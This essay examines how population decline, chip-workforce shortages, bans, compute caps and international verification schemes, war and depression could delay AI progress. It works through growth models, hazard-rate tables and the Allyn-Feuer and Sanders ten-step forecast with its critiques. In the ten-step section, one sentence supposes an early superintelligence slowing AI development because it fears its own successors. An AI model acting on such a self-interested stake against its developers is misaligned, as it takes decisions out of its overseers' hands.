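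Ideas seem to get harder to find. The case studies of research productivity that Jones uses put v at about 3 if u is 1. Doubling the stock of ideas then cuts the growth that a given population can produce to an eighth. With these values, or similar ones with a smaller u, income levels off only 60% to 90% above its starting value, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet". The stock of ideas takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level.

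Over ten years, however, population decline makes little difference. With u at 1 and v at 3, growth that starts at 1% falls to 0.77% after a decade if the population is constant and to 0.70% if it shrinks by 1% a year. Most of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. AI companies can also hire a larger share of the population. Cunningham and colleagues assume that these companies' research workforce has roughly tripled each year, so a 1% fall in population would hardly affect it.

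### Could innovation stop before human-level AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks low fertility could stop innovation for centuries. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?* (Overcoming Bias), he assumes that the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy. In his scenario, the economy grows until the population peaks in about 30 years, then shrinks as the population falls. Innovation restarts only long after fertility recovers.

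Hanson measures the innovation still to come in years of progress at the past rate. If the economy used to double every D years and now halves every H years, all the innovation that happens during the decline, however long it lasts, equals T years at the old rate:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives these totals.

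| Children per woman | Population halves every | Innovation still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1.68 | 120 years | 92 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 years | 73 years' worth |
| 1.05 | 30 years | 58 years' worth |

Hanson accepts that cheap human-level AI would prevent the pause, because machines could replace the missing people. But he expected reaching it in time to be "quite a challenge", and he called it an off chance in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It* on Overcoming Bias.

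Recent progress makes Hanson's pessimism about timing hard to defend. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, decades before Hanson's population peak. In the AI Futures Model, AI fully automates coding in 2039 even if compute is frozen from the start of 2027. The United Nations also expects the population to peak later than Hanson does, in the 2080s. The pause would come first only if AI progress stalled for a generation or more.

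Jones also allows that AI could keep ideas growing while the population falls, but doubts that this will transform the economy quickly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Tasks that machines can't do are "weak links" because they limit the benefit of automating the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on Jones's argument to predict only modest gains in the medium term.

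Jones and Tonetti (2026) build this idea into a model in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Even if machines eventually take over every task, explosive growth is decades away. If people permanently keep some tasks, growth slows in the long run, and the number of people would still matter.

The weak-link argument is about the whole economy, but AI research could be automated much earlier. A falling population would then no longer reduce the number of AI researchers, though it could still reduce the number of people who build power stations and chip factories. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, Sumner argues that AI makes the distant future, including population trends, almost impossible to forecast.

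### The workforce in Taiwan and South Korea

Population decline could affect chipmaking before it affects research, because Taiwan and South Korea have some of the world's lowest birth rates. Statistics Korea projected in 2023 that South Korea's working-age population would fall from 36.7 million in 2022 to 16.6 million in 2072. It would fall by about 3.3 million, or 9%, in the first ten years. Taiwan's National Development Council projects that the island's working-age population will fall by more than half between 2024 and 2070.

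Chip companies need only a small part of this workforce. TSMC employs more than 80,000 people, mostly in Taiwan, or about one in 200 of the island's working-age residents. It can pay more than other employers, and advanced factories are already highly automated. Plants can also recruit abroad, as King Yuan did. The number of young engineers is likely to be the tighter limit, because low birth rates reduce it long before they halve the whole workforce. Over the next decade this could raise costs and slow the opening of new factories, but the effect is small compared with the growth in the computing power of new AI chips, which is 2.5 times a year.

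### Bans, court orders and treaties

A legal limit can slow AI progress even when chips, money and people are plentiful, and its effect depends mostly on what it covers. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would delay their milestone past 2043, compared with 30% for war and 10% for pandemics. They expected governments to act once AI threatened people's jobs and national security.

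Local bans on data centres restrict where companies can build. Since 2022, for example, Dutch rules have kept new data centres larger than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts out of nearly all of the Netherlands. Companies can usually build somewhere else, so bans mostly cause delay. If they delayed a tenth of all new capacity by a year, and compute otherwise grew 2.5-fold a year, the world's total would be less than a month behind. Bans would matter much more if they spread to most of the places with enough power, because companies would then have nowhere to run new chips.

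A court-ordered halt would bind particular companies. No such order against the development of frontier AI models was in force in early December 2026. The estimate for Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay suggests that an order to postpone a single training run might achieve little, because research would continue. An order to stop all work on new models would set the company back much further, but its competitors could carry on and might rent its idle chips.

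An international cap on compute would close that gap by covering every developer, but none is in force. The European Union's AI Act uses training compute only to decide which models face extra duties. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but still allows developers to train such models.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how countries could check that nobody was exceeding a cap. Inspectors would track AI chips from the factory, count them in data centres and install cameras to confirm they stayed there. Each data centre would record what its chips did, and inspectors would rerun some of the work to check the records. The operator would then have to show that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

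Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry answers to users' questions, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Most of the methods that Scher and Thiergart examine would need years of development, though physical inspections could begin immediately.

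### How a fixed cap weakens

Under a cap on training compute, effective compute can still grow, because it also depends on algorithms. If a treaty limited each training run to a tenth of the compute used today, a new model would at first have a tenth of today's effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, effective compute would reach 30% of today's level after one year and 90% after two, and would pass today's level soon afterwards.

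Whether efficiency would keep tripling without larger runs is uncertain. The table shows how the result changes with the rate, using estimates given earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to regain today's effective compute | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 years | 0.8 times today's |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 24 times today's |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10,000 times today's |

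The cap would still cause a long delay. In the earlier example, capped developers would need 2.1 years to get back to where they started. Without the cap, effective compute would have grown 12-fold a year, or about 180-fold over that time. After recovering, the developers would progress at 44% of the old speed. Existing models would remain in use, so AI would not become less capable when the cap began.

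Developers might recover faster if the cap covered only the size of each training run. They could use the spare chips for experiments or let finished models reason for longer. They could also keep improving an old model through many small runs, unless the treaty counted all the compute used to train that model. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining but say agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference.

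Better algorithms also make cheating easier, because inspectors would have to find and watch ever smaller groups of chips. At 40% of their top speed, 5,000 H100s could train a model with a tenth of Grok 4's training compute, or 5×10²⁵ FLOP, in about nine and a half months. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, about 560 H100s could train an equally capable model in the same time two years later.

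Governments could instead lower the cap as algorithms improved. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to cut the limit by two-thirds each year to keep effective compute constant. After five years, the 5×10²⁵ limit would fall to 2×10²³ FLOP, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

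## Putting shocks into an AI forecast

To include a shock in an AI forecast, a forecaster needs its probability, its effect on compute and the resulting delay in AI. Suppose AI would reach some milestone in 2032 without a war, and a war has a 10% chance of breaking out before then. If the war would set compute back four years and delay the milestone by three, the forecast is a 90% chance of 2032 and a 10% chance of 2035. The average delay is less than four months, but the actual delay would be either zero or three years, so it is better to report both dates.

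The delay also depends on when the shock comes. In the AI Futures Model, a freeze on compute in 2027 postponed the automation of coding by nine years, while a freeze in 2029 postponed it by about one. A forecaster can account for this by running a simulation thousands of times. Each run draws a date for the milestone without shocks, draws whether and when a shock happens, and adds the delay for a shock at that date. The share of runs that reach the milestone by 2035 is the probability of reaching it by then.

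### How yearly risks accumulate

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it hasn't happened already. If the rate h stays constant, the chance of at least one shock within n years is 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ. At 3% a year, the chance of a shock within four years is 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. The periods in the table start at the end of 2026.

| Yearly chance of a shock | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2043 |
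|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| 3% | 11% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 34% | 65% | 83% |

Shocks therefore add more delay, on average, to later AI forecasts than to earlier ones. If a shock that delays AI by four years has a 3% chance of happening each year, it adds an average of about 5 months to a forecast of 2030 and 19 months to a forecast of 2043, counting only the first shock.

The 3% is an illustration. The betting odds given earlier for an invasion of Taiwan imply about 10% a year in 2028 and 2029. The rate may also change over time. If rivals become more likely to attack as one country nears a decisive lead in AI, much of the risk falls just before AI arrives, and the table understates the danger for people who expect it soon.

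Many forecasts give the chance that AI arrives by a certain year. A shock lowers that chance only if it delays AI past that year. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance by 2043, spread evenly over the 17 years. A 3% yearly risk of a shock that delays AI by four years would lower the chance only to about 46%, because AI due by 2039 would still arrive in time. If the whole 50% lay in the last four years, the chance would fall to 31%.

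### A forecast built from ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave separate odds for war, pandemic and depression, which few forecasters do. They estimated the chance of "transformative" AI by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The AI had to cost no more than $25 an hour, including training and any robot body, and be in use on a large scale by then, so a superhuman AI that was too expensive for ordinary work would not count.

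They divided the path to this goal into ten steps and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier steps succeed. The chance that two events both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so multiplying the ten estimates gives the chance of reaching the goal.

| Step, by 2043 | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people | 40% |
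| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AI past 2043 | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The figure for AI itself covers the unusual possibility that an early, expensive superintelligence warns people to stop, or slows development because it fears its own successors.

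Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying these gives 30%. They put the chance of an economic depression at 10% and the chance that it would cause a long enough delay at 50%, which gives 5%. Their pandemic figure combines a 5% chance of a long enough delay from a natural pandemic with a 5% chance from an engineered one. All these numbers are judgements, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compared them with published forecasts.

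The combined chance of avoiding delay from war, pandemic and depression is 60%. Removing all three shocks would raise the final probability only from 0.4% to 0.7%. Removing regulation and AI-caused delay as well would raise it to 1.1%, the product of the probabilities for the five technical steps. The forecast is low mainly because its authors doubted that the technology would succeed, and especially that it would become cheap enough.

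### Objections to multiplying

Readers who replied to the paper online objected that the steps are correlated. Two steps that each have a 50% chance will both succeed 25% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Better algorithms, cheaper operation and larger chip factories are probably correlated, because success in one attracts money and talent to the others.

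Sanders answered that the paper already allows for this. Its 46% estimate for chips and power assumes that AI has already completed the earlier steps, and would otherwise be much lower. This method is right but hard to apply. One critic pointed out that if companies had greatly expanded chip production, they would probably depend less on Taiwan, so a war there would do less damage. Sanders agreed that the estimate for war might rely too much on where factories are today.

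Critics also questioned the order of the steps, because if the first five have all succeeded, transformative AI already exists and a war can no longer delay it. Sanders's explanation makes the calculation coherent. The first five steps give the chance of success in a world without disruptions, and the last five give the chance that nothing disrupts a world that was on course.

The forecast accounts for events that could delay AI but omits those that could speed it up. A critic suggested three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AI, and an economic boom that brings much more money into the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting AI back on course to meet the deadline, the forecast would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be about 3%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events and accepted that they lead to much higher numbers.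 The critic also acknowledged that if the technical odds really are as low as 1%, AI misses the deadline by decades in most scenarios, and a boom would rarely make up the difference.

The most important objection about shocks is that a war would delay AI, making it harder but not impossible to build by 2043. One critic argued that forecasters should add up such setbacks instead of treating each as a test that AI must pass. Sanders replied that the 70% is the chance that no war delays AI past 2043, not the chance of avoiding war. The paper assumes that AI would otherwise arrive in the last few years before the deadline. In that case, losing TSMC for a few years would have about an even chance of delaying AI past 2043.

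The reply is sound, but it means the shock figures can't be reused without adjustment in a forecast with a different date. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects transformative AI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the estimated risks substantially. Some of the figures are also based on little evidence. Another critic noted that research papers, patents and the size of AI models had shown no clear slowdown after past financial crises. The critic thought that perhaps one severe crisis in ten would derail AI, not one in two, which would raise the estimated chance that a depression doesn't derail AI from 95% to 99%.

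A broader complaint is that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. To show that their method can also produce high probabilities, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied it to the year 2100 and got 41%. In that version, the combined chance of avoiding delay from war, pandemic and depression is 84%, compared with 60% for 2043. More shocks will happen by 2100, but the world will have more time to recover from them.

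### What progress has overtaken

Several of the technical assumptions now look too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, or as much as 100,000 to a million H100 chips. If AI needed that much, all the AI chips in the world in May 2026 could have replaced only 20 to 200 people. AI systems already do far more work than that. The paper did allow for wide error, giving an 80% chance that AI would need between a ten-thousandth and 10,000 times as much compute as a brain. Sanders later said he could easily be persuaded to lower the estimate by a factor of 10 or more, which would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16% for running costs. That change alone would still leave the final answer below 1%.

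The paper also doubted that AI could learn quickly without years of feedback from the real world. Reinforcement learning has largely removed that obstacle in mathematics and programming, where developers can run many attempts at once and check them automatically. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* reports that GPT-4 did little better than guessing on a test of PhD-level science questions in 2023, and that OpenAI's o1 matched experts a year later. In October 2026, AI solved hundreds of important problems in mathematics. The doubt remains reasonable for skills that AI can practise only slowly in the physical world. Even there, driverless taxis, which the paper used as an example of slow progress, now carry passengers in several American cities.

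Investment has also grown faster than the authors expected. They thought one company might find it extremely difficult to raise $100 billion for a speculative AI project. Amazon alone made $79 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, though not all of it was for AI. They also thought expensive or roughly human-level AI was unlikely to speed up AI research much, but METR concluded in October 2026 that AI was probably the main reason Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed.

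Other assumptions have held up better. Robots still can't do most physical jobs, and no AI can do nearly all human work at any price. Most newer forecasts are about automating coding or AI research. The paper's goal is much harder to reach, so a low probability for it doesn't contradict a high probability for theirs.

Technical progress makes shocks more important to the result. If the first three steps in the table were certain, the same method would give a 10% chance of AI by 2043, or 17% without war, pandemic and depression. Those shocks would then lower the forecast by 7 percentage points instead of 0.3. But in that case AI would probably arrive well before 2043, so a shock would be less likely to delay it past the deadline than the paper assumes.

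### By 2030, or more slowly

The hazard example assumes the risk of a shock is the same every year. Benjamin Todd considers it a mistake to treat the chance of advanced AI this way, in an article for 80,000 Hours first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. He asks when developers will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. Unlike the 2023 paper's definition, this one doesn't require robots.

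Todd argues that discovery is most likely while the inputs to research are growing fastest. The compute available for training and running AI grows about threefold a year, and the number of researchers is also rising quickly. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 in March 2025. Neither trend can continue for long, so either AI will become good enough by about 2028–2032 to keep progress going by itself, or progress will slow and the chance of reaching AGI will fall each year.

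Chips are the main constraint in this argument, because AI chips can't keep taking manufacturing capacity from phones and other products for much longer. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity. This category seems to be narrower than advanced logic, of which AI used about 12% in 2025. After one more doubling, AI chip production could grow only as fast as new factories open. If ASML's machines allowed chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029, and chips improved by 30% a year, compute would grow by a little over 50% a year.

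If compute grew by 50% a year, it would take more than five years to grow as much as it now does in two. Todd estimates that two years of progress would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the number of researchers also stopped growing quickly. Electricity could become a limit too, since another tenfold increase in AI chips after 2028 might need 40% of American supply.

Recovery from a shock would also take longer if compute grew more slowly. At 50% growth a year, recovering from the loss of half of all compute would take more than 20 months. People who expect AI in the late 2030s therefore have more reason to worry about shocks, because there is more time for one to happen and recovery would be slower.

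The timing of Todd's slowdown is less certain than its direction. CSET made a similar argument in 2022, but compute kept growing about fivefold a year. Todd notes that TSMC spent only $150 billion on new capacity in five years, so an AI industry with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for much more. AI may also replace the missing researchers. Todd gives a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects within a few years, a 30% chance that this happens more slowly but before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes. He says these numbers can change by 25 points from one day to the next.

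### Which forecasts include shocks

Todd's odds apply "absent a major pause", and the article doesn't say how much, if at all, they account for war or depression. 80,000 Hours says an economic crisis, a conflict over Taiwan, another disaster or a regulatory crackdown could delay larger training runs by several years. A footnote cites a 25% chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, from the forecasting site Metaculus in February 2025, and suggests that new American factories could restore chip supplies within a couple of years. If Taiwan's factories were destroyed, three to five years seems more likely.

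The best-known quantitative models concentrate on steady trends. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes three earlier ones: a report by Cotra that predicted a median date of 2050, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI's GATE. In that description, their main inputs are the compute needed for advanced AI, the share of research that AI can automate, and improvements in software, and do not include wars or crashes. The project's own model makes compute and the research workforce grow more slowly in later years, according to a reply by one of its forecasters on the project's blog. This gradual slowdown delays AI somewhat in nearly every simulated future, whereas a war would delay it by years in a few futures and not at all in the rest.

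The project's experiments with frozen compute show what a sudden stop in compute growth would do to AI progress, but not how likely such a stop is. In the war games linked to AI 2027, a scenario by several of the same forecasters, players take the roles of governments and companies from April 2027. Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games end in a world war, but most still end with superintelligence. The games are useful for finding out how a crisis might begin, but how often players start a war is poor evidence of how often governments would.

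*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* asks for forecasts of AI progress that assume a war happens, and notes that the existing discussion was more than two years old. Readers could combine such a forecast with their own odds of war, but without one they have to adjust published forecasts themselves. If Todd's 40% leaves out shocks and covers the years up to 2030, a 3% yearly risk of a shock would reduce it to 35% if every shock delayed AI past that date, and by less otherwise. On the same worst-case assumption, a 10% yearly risk would reduce it to 26%.

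Adjusting a forecast for shocks can count the same risk twice. Trends in compute since 2010 already include the COVID-19 pandemic and the chip shortage that followed, so a forecast that extends them allows for disruptions of that size, and only worse shocks need to be added. Those shocks can also overlap. A war over Taiwan would cause a recession, so adding the full risk of war to the full risk of recession would exaggerate the total.
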